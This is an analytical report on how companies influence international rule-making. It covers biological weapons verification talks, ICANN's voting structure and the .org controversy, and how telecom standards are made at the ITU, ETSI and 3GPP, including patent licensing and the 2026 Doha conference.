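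Ward had an interest in spreading the blame, but his account of these positions draws largely on the governments' own working papers. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Modest Progress* also concludes that the hard-line developing countries were no keener on a protocol than the United States seemed to be. Because the United States rejected it, they never had to show whether they would have compromised.

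If the talks had produced a protocol, the lack of a partnership with industry would probably have mattered most in the Senate. Chemical companies had worked with negotiators for years before the chemical treaty was signed, whereas the PhRMA and FAS article came five years into the biological talks and less than a year before they collapsed. The biological draft also had only export guidelines, not trade limits like those that had worried chemical companies, so drug companies had less reason to want the United States to join. The chemical treaty passed the Senate only narrowly even with the chemical industry's support, so a protocol that drug companies merely tolerated would have had a poor chance.

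### Is verification back on the table?

The Obama administration did not revive the protocol, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy group, attributed to the same worries about biodefence and company secrets. In 2022, a review conference of the convention's parties set up a working group on strengthening the convention, with compliance and verification as one of its seven topics.

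By the end of the group's August 2026 session, governments had formally or informally settled 93.5 percent of its draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The settled text included almost all of a list of subjects that future talks on verification might cover. Verification is therefore open for discussion again, but governments are not yet negotiating inspections. The draft would also set up a body to review scientific developments and another to promote cooperation between countries.

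The group had only five working days left, in December. In August, Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding". On 7 December the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the group that advances in AI and biotechnology were making biological weapons easier to develop, and that the convention still had no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

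Companies have little visible role in this work. The August report from CBW Events describes diplomats settling the text in small groups led by one or two countries, and it mentions no company or trade association. This may not matter much while governments are only listing topics. If the next review conference, in 2027, opens negotiations on inspections, delegates will need to know what an inspector can see at a vaccine plant without learning its secrets. The companies that run those plants are best placed to help delegates test this.

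## How much power do companies hold in ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names?

Companies vote on the rules at the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), while governments mostly advise. In the talks on tobacco, chemical weapons and germ weapons, governments made the decisions and companies tried to influence them. ICANN is the best-known multistakeholder body, meaning an institution in which companies, governments, engineers and civil society share in decisions. It is a private non-profit corporation under California law rather than a treaty body, and it binds companies through contracts.

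### Names, registries and registrars

Devices on the internet find each other by number, and the domain name system translates names such as example.org into those numbers. A computer works through the name from the right, so it first looks up which machines hold the list of names ending in .org. Their addresses are in a short master file called the root zone. ICANN coordinates what goes into that file, and an ending that is missing from it is useless to almost everyone.

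Each domain ending has a registry, which keeps its list of names. The American company Verisign runs .com, and the non-profit Public Interest Registry runs .org. Registrars such as GoDaddy and Namecheap sell names to the public and pay the registry a wholesale price for each one. ICANN has contracts with the registries of generic endings like these and with the registrars that sell names under them. Country endings such as .de mostly follow national law and policy.

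ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) forbid it to regulate what websites contain and disclaim any government-granted regulatory authority. Its power comes from its contracts with registries and registrars. A registry that breaks its contract can lose its domain ending, and a registrar that does so can lose the right to sell names.

### Why the United States chose a private corporation

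In the mid-1990s the computer scientist Jon Postel kept the root zone's records at the University of Southern California under a contract with the US government. The company Network Solutions had a monopoly on registering .com, .net and .org names. As the web became commercial, trademark owners and would-be competitors objected to this arrangement. In 1997 a committee of engineers and trademark specialists tried to move the system to Geneva, with support from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, but the US government would not accept the plan.

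In June 1998 the Commerce Department published a policy paper that concluded that neither governments nor intergovernmental organisations should manage internet names, and called for a new private non-profit corporation to do so. ICANN's founders incorporated it in California that September, and the department kept a supervisory role.

Speed was one reason for choosing a body other than the ITU. CircleID's *Decoding Internet Governance Stakeholders, Part 2*, by Mark Datysgeld, who sits on one of ICANN's councils, draws on interviews with early business participants. One recalled that people who knew the ITU thought its decision-making "too slow for the fast-evolving Internet" and lobbied for something else. Internet engineers also had a grievance from the 1970s, when an ITU committee dominated by state telephone monopolies rejected their proposal for linking networks.

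Business had a strong position in ICANN from the start. Three of the founding constituencies represented business interests (commercial users, internet providers and trademark owners), while one represented non-commercial holders of domain names. Datysgeld largely credits Marilyn Cade, AT&T's lobbyist, for this.

Many governments disliked the arrangement, mostly because one government supervised something every country depended on. They took the complaint to the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, which met in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Between the two meetings, a working group of officials, company representatives and campaigners proposed four options, some of which would have created a new intergovernmental council to oversee ICANN. The United States refused to give up its role. In Tunis, governments left ICANN in place and created the Internet Governance Forum, an annual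 meeting open to everyone that can discuss policy but not decide it. They also promised "enhanced cooperation" among governments, and have disagreed ever since about what that means. *Opening Multilateralism* (2025), an essay by the digital-rights group Global Partners Digital, counts the summit as an early case of non-state participants helping to shape a UN text.

The dispute came back in December 2012, when the ITU's members met in Dubai to revise a 1988 telecommunications treaty. Russia, China and several Arab states proposed giving governments equal rights to manage internet names and numbers. They withdrew the proposal, but the conference attached a non-binding resolution to the treaty that called for all governments to have an equal role in internet governance. Of the 144 states entitled to sign, 89 did. The United States and most European countries refused. The root zone and ICANN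 were both under American supervision, so the countries that signed had no way to transfer them to another authority.

### How a proposal becomes a rule

Suppose trademark owners want registrars to verify the phone number of everyone who registers a name under a generic ending. Their proposal goes to the council of the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), the part of ICANN that makes policy for these endings. The council's voting members sit in two houses, one for registries and registrars, which have contracts with ICANN, and one for everyone else.

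| House | Group | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted parties | Registries | 3 |
| Contracted parties | Registrars | 3 |
| Contracted parties | Appointee of ICANN's nominating committee | 1 |
| Non-contracted parties | Commercial users, including trademark owners and internet providers | 6 |
| Non-contracted parties | Non-commercial users | 6 |
| Non-contracted parties | Appointee of ICANN's nominating committee | 1 |

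The council first asks ICANN's staff for a report on the issue, a request that needs the votes of a quarter of each house or a majority of one. The staff have 45 days to produce a first version, which includes the general counsel's opinion on whether the matter falls within ICANN's mission. After public comment, the council decides whether to start formal work. Nine of the thirteen members of the non-contracted house can vote to start it even if every registry and registrar objects.

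A working group then drafts the rule, publishes it for comment and sends a final version to the council. To pass, the rule needs a majority in each house and at least one supporter from three of the four groups. If it puts new duties on registrars, their contracts may require a supermajority, which is either two-thirds of both houses or three-quarters of one house and a majority of the other. Either way, at least four of the contracted house's seven votes must be in favour. Registries and registrars hold six of those seven, so any four of them can stop the rule.

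No other group has this power. Commercial users and non-commercial users each need one more vote from their house to block a rule. If the registries and registrars agree with the commercial users, the three groups need only one appointee's vote to reach a supermajority without any non-commercial votes.

If the council approves the rule, it goes to ICANN's board, which has sixteen voting directors. If a supermajority of the council recommended the rule, the board must adopt it unless more than two-thirds of the board finds it against the interests of ICANN or its community. That takes eleven votes if every director takes part. If the board rejects the rule, it must explain why, and the council can reconsider and send the proposal back. Once the board adopts the rule, registrars' contracts require them to follow it.

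Companies have much more formal power in ICANN than employers have at the ILO. But registries and registrars cannot write rules alone, because they also need a majority of the other house.

### What governments can do

Any national government may join the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC). Each member sends one accredited representative, who must be a public official. A company employee therefore could not hold that seat, whereas shipping companies' staff have served on maritime delegations. Officials who make government policy may not serve as directors on ICANN's board, and the committee's liaison to the board has no vote.

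ICANN's board has to consider the advice of the Governmental Advisory Committee and give reasons for departing from it. If the committee agrees on its advice without any formal objection, the board can reject it only with at least 60 percent of its votes, and must then look for a solution that both sides accept.

In August 2014, ICANN's *Proposed Bylaws Amendments* (2014) called for raising the requirement to two-thirds of the eligible directors. CircleID's *Radical Shift of Power Proposed at ICANN* (2014) criticized this as a "governmental veto" that would turn ICANN into a government regulator. A group drawn from ICANN's own community settled on 60 percent in *Annex 11* (2016). The practical difference is small, because when all sixteen directors vote, an ordinary majority takes nine votes, 60 percent takes ten and two-thirds takes eleven.

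The definition of consensus probably matters more than the percentage. One formal objection removes the extra protection, so a government that likes what a company is doing can weaken all the others' advice. Even when governments reach consensus, the board can reject their advice slightly more easily than a recommendation backed by a supermajority of the council, on which no government votes.

In practice, governments have had more influence than these numbers suggest. BTW Media's *GAC advice and the governmental veto that is not called one* argues that the need to justify rejecting government advice can influence the board before it votes. The board has not always followed governments, however. In 2011 it approved the pornography ending .xxx although several governments opposed it. Brazil and Peru, which both contain part of the Amazon basin, objected to Amazon's application for .amazon.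 The committee advised against the application in 2013, and the board rejected it the next year. Amazon complained to an independent panel, which found in 2017 that the board should have judged the merits for itself instead of deferring to governments. The board let the application go ahead in 2019. Amazon got this result because it could afford to litigate, which few non-profit applicants could. More recently, governments sought changes to ICANN's auctions of contested endings. The board rejected their advice as first written but negotiated an alternative with them.

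### The end of American oversight

Until 2016, the US Commerce Department contracted with ICANN to manage the root zone and had to approve each change to it. The department rarely interfered, but other governments objected to the arrangement in principle, more loudly after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance in 2013. In March 2014 the department announced that it would give up this role, on condition that no government-led or intergovernmental body replaced it.

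When the contract ended on 1 October 2016, a new body called the Empowered Community took over supervising ICANN. ICANN's bylaws make it a non-profit association under California law, which lets it sue ICANN. Its five members are the GNSO, the bodies for country endings and for internet addresses, the committee for individual users, and the GAC.

The community can remove individual directors, recall the whole elected board, and reject ICANN's budgets and strategic plans. The board needs the community's approval to change the most important bylaws or sell substantially all of ICANN's assets. Rejecting a budget or recalling the board takes the support of four of the community's five members, so registries and registrars could not do either on their own.

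Governments do a little more than advise, because they gained a vote in the Empowered Community. But their committee, the GAC, cannot vote when the rest of the community challenges a measure that the board adopted because of the GAC's consensus advice, which is when the vote could matter most to governments. The GAC has already had a chance to influence that decision through the board. Digital Watch's *GAC discussions on issues related to ICANN accountability and new ICANN bylaws* shows that governments were still working out how to use their new position in 2017.

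The reforms also protected existing business arrangements. Nobody can challenge registry and registrar agreements in force on the day of the handover, or renewals that follow those agreements' own terms, on the ground that their terms go beyond ICANN's mission. More importantly, the community's new powers cover directors, budgets and bylaws, but not ICANN's contracts with individual registries. The most serious argument over company influence since 2016 concerned one of these contracts.

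### The price of a .org name

Charities and campaign groups use .org names. An organisation that has printed its address on its materials for twenty years can't easily move to another ending, so it has little choice but to pay what the registry charges. Until 2019, the .org contract limited increases in the registry's wholesale price to 10 percent a year.

When the contract came up for renewal, ICANN proposed dropping the price cap to bring .org into line with its standard contract for newer endings. More than 3,000 people and organisations commented, nearly all of them opposed. On 30 June 2019, ICANN signed the contract without a cap. The council had no vote, because this was a contract negotiation between ICANN and one registry. The standard contract also prevents the council's policies from limiting what a registry charges.

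Namecheap, a registrar that would have to pay any price increase, asked for an independent review of the .org contract renewal. The panel ruled in December 2022 that ICANN had breached its own transparency rules because the board had discussed the renewal in private and left the decision to staff, when it should have decided in public. The panel recommended that ICANN reconsider whether .org needed price controls, but by then the contract had been running for three and a half years.

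This episode meets the first half of the definition of capture, since the new contract favoured the registry. It is less clear whether the contract also departed from ICANN's stated aims. Under its bylaws, ICANN should rely on market mechanisms where feasible, and the registry, a non-profit, said it planned no steep price increases. But market mechanisms don't work well when customers can't leave, and ICANN ignored almost everyone who made this objection.

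In November 2019, less than five months after ICANN removed the cap, the Internet Society announced that it would sell the Public Interest Registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. Fadi Chehadé, a former chief executive of ICANN, was advising the buyer. Removing the cap made the registry more valuable to an investor, although nobody has shown that ICANN did so with a sale in mind.

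The contract required ICANN's consent to a change of control. Charities, digital-rights groups and members of the US Congress protested, and Ethos offered to limit price rises for some years. On 15 April 2020, California's attorney general, who supervises non-profits in the state, urged ICANN to refuse, and two weeks later the board did. Its reasons included the registry's change from a non-profit to a company answerable to investors, and the $360 million of debt the registry would have to carry.

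The board's refusal is good evidence that registries and their investors do not simply control ICANN. It is weaker evidence that ICANN's own system works, because the board decided after California had intervened. The US federal government ended its oversight of ICANN in 2016, but California still oversaw it under state charity law. A multistakeholder body in a country with weaker charity law might have approved the sale.

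### Who pays ICANN

Registries and registrars provide most of ICANN's income, largely through a small fee on each name registered or renewed. Datysgeld traces the model to Ron Andruff, an early member of the business constituency, who proposed 25 cents per name per year when ICANN had few staff and little money. Datysgeld writes that the companies selling names at that time understood policy questions better than their customers did, and that ICANN had too few experts to help the customers catch up, a situation Berman would call information capture.

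The fee gives ICANN, like its contractors, a reason to want more names sold. It gives ICANN no reason to want higher prices, because it is a fixed sum per name and not a share of the price, so it is a poor explanation for the end of the .org cap. A separate deal with Verisign looks worse. In 2020 ICANN agreed to let Verisign raise .com's wholesale price by up to 7 percent in four of every six years, which the US government had allowed in 2018. Verisign also agreed to give ICANN $20 million over five years for security work. The payment may well have been for a good cause, but a regulator in most countries could not accept one from a company whose price limits it had just loosened.

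### Naming the client

Trademark lawyers and consultants take part in ICANN's working groups, often on behalf of clients. Participants in the GNSO file a statement of interest, but its rules let a lawyer leave out a client's name if professional ethics forbid disclosure. Other members of a working group may therefore not know whom a lawyer represents.

In *ICANN Policymaking Should Be Even More Transparent* (CircleID, 2022), the Public Interest Registry asked that participants name their clients or employers "without exception". The Intellectual Property Constituency, which represents trademark interests, replied in 2023 that the wording could force lawyers to disclose their whole client lists, including clients with no interest in ICANN. It suggested that lawyers describe a client in general terms and say whether that client also took part elsewhere in ICANN. A task force proposed new wording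 for the disclosure exemption that April, according to a background note by ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), but the groups still disagreed. DiBiase (2024), writing for the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), told the GAC in a letter where to find each group's position.

ICANN drafted a code of conduct that would make lawyers name their clients. *ICANN lawyers want to keep their clients secret* (Murphy, 2024) reports that registrars and governments supported it, while the trademark constituency argued that it would violate clients' human rights.

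A rule could address the constituency's reasonable worry about full client lists by requiring lawyers to disclose only the client they represent on the matter under discussion. The constituency's broader objection is hard to accept, because someone who helps write a rule for the whole internet is not in the position of a defendant consulting a lawyer in private. The tobacco treaty already requires observers to declare their ties, although they cannot vote.

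Registries and registrars also have an interest in this, because they would often bear the cost of rules that trademark owners ask for, and it is easier to argue against a named company. Defenders of the ICANN model expect commercial rivals to expose one another in this way. Namecheap's challenge to the .org contract was another example. The dispute over WHOIS, the public directory of who holds each name, is less encouraging. Trademark owners wanted the data, privacy advocates wanted anonymity, and registrars worried about the cost. Datysgeld writes that the issue remains only partly resolved, more than twenty years after it began. Competition between interests can block decisions as well as prevent any one group from taking over.

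### Open records, uneven numbers

ICANN publishes far more than most treaty bodies. The board must post its resolutions within two business days and a preliminary report within seven. On policies that substantially affect the internet or third parties, it must publish its reasons and each director's vote. Directors declare their business ties every year and may not vote where they have a direct financial interest. The board can still withhold legal and personnel matters, and other subjects if three-quarters of the directors present agree. The independent review of the .org contract showed that discussions could also fall outside these rules if they never reached a formal vote.

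Supporters can also point to the domain name system's stability under ICANN. It grew from a few million names to hundreds of millions, and the 2016 handover caused no disruption. But much of the credit belongs to the engineers who run the root servers, and they might have done as well under another arrangement.

Groups made up mainly of businesses hold twelve of the council's twenty votes, while non-commercial users, who represent the public, hold six. Registries and large companies can pay staff to follow every working group for years, but most non-commercial participants are volunteers. Datysgeld notes that small firms also struggle to justify the time and usually can't get the travel support available to others.

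Participation is also uneven between regions. By his count, the business constituency's North American membership rose from 14 in 2001 to 31 in 2024, while its European membership fell from 27 to 8. African membership rose from 1 to 10, mostly because of Nigerian firms. The number of telecom companies fell from 10 to 2, while the number of technology firms rose from 9 to 22.

### The UN review and the new endings

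Governments reopened the question in 2025, twenty years after Tunis. According to Global Partners Digital (2025), developing countries complained that governments and industry in the Global North increasingly shaped decisions that affected them. Some wanted a segment for governments at the Internet Governance Forum, while the European Union and others wanted to keep the forum mixed.

The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly*, adopted on 17 December 2025, reaffirmed that internet governance must remain "global and multi-stakeholder in nature". It made the Internet Governance Forum permanent and asked it to set up a dialogue among governments "with the participation of all stakeholders". It also repeated the Tunis promise of enhanced cooperation, so governments that want a larger role still have a text to cite. CircleID's *WSIS+20 A Small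 Light of Hope in a Darkening Political Landscape* reports that no state asked for a vote, although India thought the document lacked ambition. The next full review is due in 2035. Companies kept their position at ICANN mostly because governments could not agree on an alternative.

Meanwhile, ICANN opened its first general round of applications for new domain endings since 2012. ICANN (2026) invited businesses, communities and governments to apply between 30 April and 12 August. Domain Incite reported that the basic fee was $227,000. Applicants who qualified for support could have the fee reduced by 75 to 85 percent.

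On 17 November, ICANN confirmed that 1,610 applications would go forward. CaptainDNS's *New gTLD 2026* (2026) counts 864 from North America and 504 from Europe, together 85 percent of the total. Africa has 16, and Latin America and the Caribbean have 11. Only 50 applications came from applicants in the support programme. The fees may explain some of this, but an organisation also needs the technical means to run a domain ending and a reason to want one. Whatever the cause, the figures support the developing countries' complaint.

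Governments have until 16 March 2027 to send applicants early warnings, and they can advise the board to refuse an application. Outsiders can file formal objections by the same date. The 2012 round received 1,930 applications and produced 1,241 new domain endings, so many of the current applications will probably succeed.

Some applicants want the same ending, such as .agent, which had 13 applicants in October, among them Google, Meta and OpenAI. The 2026 rules forbid applicants to pay rivals to withdraw, which was common after 2012. If the rivals cannot resolve the conflict in a permitted way, ICANN auctions the ending and keeps the proceeds. The 2016 auction for .web brought ICANN $135 million.

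## How do companies write telecom standards in bodies where governments also sit?

A phone made in Vietnam works on a network in Brazil because manufacturers and operators follow the same technical standards. Two kinds of organization write most of these standards. In the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, companies pay to join and do much of the technical work, but only states vote on treaties. In the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) and the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which writes the specifications for mobile networks, companies are full members and can vote. Many firms belong to all three.

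### Paying members of a UN agency

European governments founded the ITU in 1865 to connect their telegraph networks. It has 194 member states and more than 1,000 members from industry and academia (ITU, 2026). Its three sectors deal with radio, technical standards and development. A company can join a sector as a Sector Member, which usually costs at least 31,800 Swiss francs a year in the standards sector. Associates pay less but may work in only one study group, the ITU's name for a technical committee. Fees and other restrictions make it hard for campaign groups to take part, according to Global Partners Digital's *International Telecommunication Union*.

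Companies also give money beyond their fees. The ITU told its Council in 2026 that Sector Members had provided 4.3 million of about 24.5 million francs in contributions outside the regular budget, compared with 7.3 million from member states. This gives companies far less leverage than the Gates Foundation had at the WHO, although some of the sponsorship paid for events such as the ITU's AI for Good summit, where companies have an interest in being seen.

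Company engineers in the ITU's study groups submit proposals, edit drafts and can chair meetings. The resulting standards, called Recommendations, are voluntary, but governments can write them into law or supplier contracts. The ITU has two ways of approving Recommendations.

The fast route, which dates from 2001, is for purely technical matters such as video compression. Once a study group agrees that a draft is ready, the ITU posts it for four weeks so that states and Sector Members can comment. If nobody raises a substantive point, the draft becomes a standard. Otherwise the experts revise it and either post it for another three weeks or take it to the next study group meeting. If the meeting cannot agree, the draft still passes unless at least two of the governments present oppose it.

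The ITU uses its slow approval route for standards with policy or regulatory effects, such as those on telephone numbering. After the study group declares a draft mature, the ITU gives governments, but not companies, at least three months to say whether the group may approve it. At least 70 percent of the replies must be favourable, and a single government can still stop the draft by opposing it at the meeting where the group decides.

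So a single government can block a standard on the slow route and two can on the fast route, but companies cannot block one on either, however many object. Veto rights are a weaker guide to who shapes the drafting. A ministry with two telecoms engineers cannot check hundreds of company proposals, so a standard may go unopposed because no government has studied it. Berman's information capture is a real risk here, especially on the fast route, where silence counts as agreement.

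### Dividing up the airwaves

Radio signals cross borders, so states decide by treaty which services may use which frequencies. World radiocommunication conferences revise this treaty, the Radio Regulations, every three or four years. The ITU has announced that the next conference will meet in Shanghai at the end of 2027.

Each conference proposes the agenda for the one after it, which gives companies years to prepare. Suppose satellite operators want a band that mobile networks already use. Engineers from both industries model how much the signals would interfere and submit their studies to the ITU. A preparatory meeting condenses the studies into a few options. Governments then coordinate in six regional groups, and most of them arrive at the conference with a joint position.

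Company engineers are useful to governments at every step because they know the equipment. Staff of a Sector Member can only observe the conference, so many engineers join national delegations instead, as shipping companies' staff do at the maritime agency. In the United States, an advisory committee drawn largely from industry also recommends positions to the telecoms regulator before the conference. Company staff on a delegation are supposed to argue for the country's position, which their company has often helped to form.

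Rivalry between industries provides some protection. At the 2023 conference in Dubai, mobile operators and makers of Wi-Fi equipment both wanted the upper part of the 6-gigahertz band. The conference marked it for mobile networks in Europe, Africa and the Middle East, and a few countries elsewhere did the same through footnotes to the treaty. The United States had already opened the whole 6-gigahertz band to Wi-Fi in 2020. Each industry had the support of some governments, and the treaty allowed both uses.

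Weather forecasters did worse in 2019. Satellites measure water vapour from the faint signal it naturally emits at about 23.8 gigahertz, and mobile companies wanted to run 5G in a band just above that. The World Meteorological Organization asked that year's World Radiocommunication Conference in Egypt to limit leakage from 5G base stations into the satellites' band to −55 decibel watts. The conference settled on −33, tightening to −39 for equipment that comes into service after 1 September 2027. Because the scale is logarithmic, even the stricter limit allows about forty times as much leakage as the forecasters wanted.

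This comes close to capture, because protecting existing services from interference is one of the treaty's purposes. But the American regulator, like the mobile industry, had money at stake. It had just raised about $2 billion by auctioning licences in the neighbouring band, and it had wanted a far looser limit than the one the conference adopted. European regulators had proposed a limit of −42, so they were also willing to accept more interference than the forecasters were.

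Once a conference ends, disputes over the rules go to the Radio Regulations Board. Its 12 elected members interpret the treaty and settle conflicts that affect infrastructure worth billions of dollars, according to Alexander (2026), *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*. The United States and China both won seats in November 2026.

### Where companies vote

European telephone administrations set up ETSI in 1988 and admitted manufacturers, operators and research bodies alongside governments. Ten years later it joined with Asian and American standards bodies to create 3GPP, which now has seven regional partners, including one each from China, India and South Korea. Companies take part in 3GPP by joining one of these partners. The partners publish 3GPP's specifications as their own standards.

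Governments still have a say in what a new generation of mobile technology must achieve. For 5G, the ITU set the performance requirements, 3GPP's companies designed a system to meet them, and the ITU evaluated and endorsed the result. Work on 6G is being divided the same way. In the Council of the European Union's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026), EU governments supported a 6G framework developed "in close collaboration" with standards bodies including 3GPP.

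3GPP tries to decide everything by consensus, meaning that nobody with a substantial interest keeps up an objection. The meeting's chair judges whether consensus has been reached. If a few firms hold out against a clear majority, the chair can declare a working agreement, and the objectors must then accept it or force a vote.

A proposal needs 71 percent of the votes cast to pass, and abstentions do not count. Each member that has attended enough recent meetings gets one vote, regardless of size. But a corporate group can have several members, because its subsidiaries may join separately.

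ETSI uses the same 71 percent threshold but weights votes largely by telecoms turnover. The smallest companies have one vote and the largest have 45, so six of the largest would together have more than twice as many votes as 130 of the smallest.

| | One vote per member | Votes weighted by turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Total votes | 136 | 400 |
| Votes needed to pass | 97 | 284 |
| Votes needed to stop it | 40 | 117 |
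| Can three large firms stop it alone? | No, they need 37 small firms | Yes, with 135 votes |
| Can 100 small firms stop it alone? | Yes | No |

Under the weighted system, the six giants cannot pass a proposal alone because their 270 votes fall 14 short, but any three of them can block one. Under the 3GPP system, abstentions help the objectors. If 36 of the small firms abstain, only 100 votes count, and 30 votes against are enough to block the proposal instead of 40.

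Because fewer than a third of the votes can block a proposal, firms have good reason to trade concessions before a vote. In late 2016, 3GPP had to choose how 5G signals would correct transmission errors. Huawei backed polar codes, while Qualcomm, Samsung and others preferred an older method, LDPC. The members chose LDPC for data and polar codes for the control signals that manage a connection. Companies vote in their own name but can still face pressure to vote for their country. Eighteen months after the 5G decision, Chinese internet users accused the computer maker Lenovo of disloyalty for having at one stage backed LDPC over Huawei's method, and its founder had to defend its votes in public.

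The European Commission complained in its 2022 standards strategy that ETSI's weighted voting gave some multinationals more votes than the bodies representing whole countries' interests. The EU then changed its law so that, since July 2023, only delegates of national standards bodies may decide on the European standards that the Commission requests to support EU legislation. Companies still draft these standards. As at the WHO in 2016, governments tightened the terms of companies' participation when they disliked the results. The new rule does not cover most 3GPP specifications.

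### Why a patent is worth a seat

A company that gets its patented invention into a mobile standard can collect royalties on every phone that uses it, including its competitors' phones. Such a patent is called standard-essential, meaning that nobody can build a compliant product without infringing it. Without limits on licensing, the owner could refuse other companies a licence or demand excessive royalties once the whole industry had adopted the standard.

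ETSI's patent policy, which dates from the 1990s, is meant to prevent this. Members must make reasonable efforts to tell ETSI about patents that may prove essential. The director-general then asks the owner to promise, within three months, to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. If the owner refuses, ETSI looks for a technical alternative and may stop work on that part of the standard. Companies that join 3GPP through another partner accept that partner's similar policy.

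The promise limits what companies can earn from licensing but still lets them charge for it. For 5G phones, Ericsson announced a rate of up to $5 per handset, Nokia up to €3 and Huawei up to $2.50. Qualcomm asks for 3.25 percent of the price of a typical 5G phone, up to a cap, and earns more than $5 billion a year from licensing. ETSI does not define a fair rate, so companies argue about it in court. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court ruled in Unwired Planet v Huawei that English judges could set the terms of a worldwide licence.

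ETSI also does not check whether declared patents are essential. David Goodman and Robert Myers had engineers examine 732 patent families that owners had declared essential to 3G, and the engineers judged only about a fifth to be essential. Declaring too many takes little effort, and a long list strengthens a company's position in negotiations.

Royalties give each company a reason to prefer a specification that needs its own patents, even when a simpler one would do. Defenders reply that royalties also pay for research that companies would otherwise keep secret or not do at all. That is a fair point, and mobile networks have improved enormously under this system.

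### Measuring influence

3GPP puts its meeting documents and attendance lists online, so researchers can study company influence there far better than in most treaty talks. Rudi Bekkers, René Bongard and Alessandro Nuvolari (2011) found that a patent's chance of being listed as essential to a 3G standard depended on the invention's technical value, but more on its owner's involvement in writing the standard. Byeongwoo Kang and Bekkers found in *Just-in-time patents and the development of standards* (2015) that companies often filed patents just before a 3GPP meeting and sent the inventors to it. These patents tended to have less technical merit than others.

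Much of the persuasion happens outside the formal meetings. Aija Leiponen's *Competing Through Cooperation* (2008) compared companies' work in 3GPP with their membership of outside alliances and industry consortia, where firms can test ideas and find supporters beforehand. Companies that took part in such consortia contributed more to new specifications, especially if they met other 3GPP members there. This is a correlation, and keen, well-funded companies probably do more of both. Even so, it suggests that a rule-maker who watches only the formal meetings will miss part of the negotiation.

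Chairs are supposed to be neutral, but they have influence because they set the agenda and judge when the room has reached consensus. Chinese firms held few such posts when 3GPP began. Justus Baron and Olia Kanevskaia (2021) traced leadership positions across standards bodies and found that the Chinese share rose strongly. A European engineer employed by Huawei chaired one of 3GPP's three top-level groups from 2015 and moved to chair another in 2019.

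These counts are better evidence of effort than of Chinese state influence, although Western politicians often use them to measure the latter. Huawei spends heavily on research and sends large teams to meetings, China has the world's biggest mobile market, and members elect the chairs. Holding posts is also weak evidence of results, since any contested decision still needs 71 percent of the votes. The counts would be more worrying if Chinese companies routinely voted together on instructions, and the case of Lenovo shows that they do not always do so and that some people think they should.

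After the US government restricted exports to Huawei in 2019, American firms became unsure whether they could lawfully discuss technology with the company in standards meetings, and some held back. This weakened American companies in committees where the government wanted them to compete. In June 2020 the Commerce Department changed the rule so that they could take part again.

### New IP

Huawei took one of its most ambitious ideas, a new design for the internet's basic protocols, to the ITU instead. In September 2019, it joined China Mobile, China Unicom and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology in proposing that the ITU study the design, which they called "New IP". They argued that the existing protocols, which date from the 1970s, would not cope with holographic calls, remote surgery or networks that combined satellites with ground equipment, and that the ITU should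 design a replacement from the top down.

The *Financial Times* drew wide attention to the proposal in March 2020. Critics said New IP would make it much easier for network operators, many of them state-owned, to identify users and cut off their traffic. Huawei said it was responding to technical needs and that the research was open to everyone. The public documents described goals more than a finished design, so outsiders could not use them to settle the argument about control.

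Huawei took its proposal to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) rather than the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the internet's protocols. Anyone can join IETF discussions for free, participants speak as individuals, and governments have no special standing. In the ITU, a proposal carries more weight if a ministry backs it, and many developing countries look to ITU standards when they buy equipment. The IETF told the ITU that it saw no evidence that the existing protocols could not evolve to meet the needs Huawei described.

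The United States, Britain and other European countries objected, and the ITU's study groups did not take up the plan, though parts of it came back under other names. The proposal was unlikely to succeed from the start, because a standard with such obvious policy effects belongs in the ITU's slower approval process, where one government can block it. That veto slows the ITU's work, but it also protected the internet from a redesign that one company and one state wanted. It could also let a single government block a change that has nearly universal support.

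Before the ITU's latest conference, the Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) still warned against proposals that would centralise control over internet routing and addressing in the ITU.

### What governments decided in Doha

The plenipotentiary conference, which meets every four years, sets the ITU's budget and programme, elects its leaders and can amend its founding treaties. Governments last met for it in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. Sector Members attend as observers. They generally do not chair meetings and have little time to speak in the main sessions, but they can join smaller ad hoc meetings and talk to delegations. The Internet Society, a Sector Member, advised supporters to approach governments early, during the regional meetings where those governments form their positions.

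Business groups have long wanted a larger role. At the 2022 conference, USCIB, an American business association, supported opening the Council's working group on internet policy to Sector Members. The Internet Society expected governments in Doha to discuss proposals for stronger industry participation.

The outcome of the participation proposals is not yet public. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 of the 194 member states attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, but the ITU has restricted the provisional text to authorised users. The Internet Society had expected no changes to the ITU's founding treaties, so companies almost certainly still have no vote at the conference. 3GPP, which companies run, is much more open with its documents.

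AI caused a sharper dispute. In 2022, the United States and Canada were among the governments that proposed the ITU's first plenipotentiary resolution on AI, number 214. The ITU's secretary-general has since reported on a programme that covers technical solutions, training, standards and policy. This time the United States wanted to rewrite the resolution. Anthony Rutkowski, a telecoms consultant who opposed the change, described the proposal in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*. It would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", deleted references to shared concerns and barred the ITU from work supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics. Five other proposals, from African states, European states, Arab states, Australia, and China, India and Vietnam jointly, sought only modest changes.

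Governments reached consensus on AI, according to the title of the closing announcement in ITU's *Press Releases, Media Advisories and Statements*. CircleID's account lists AI standards for security and interoperability among the agreed priorities, along with technical training for developing countries. The American proposal might have allowed this work, so the priorities do not show whether the ban on governance work survived. The final text of Resolution 214 will settle that. If the ban is in it, engineers from AI companies can still write technical standards at the ITU, but governments will have to discuss rules for those companies somewhere else.

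## How do environmental treaties handle the industries they regulate?

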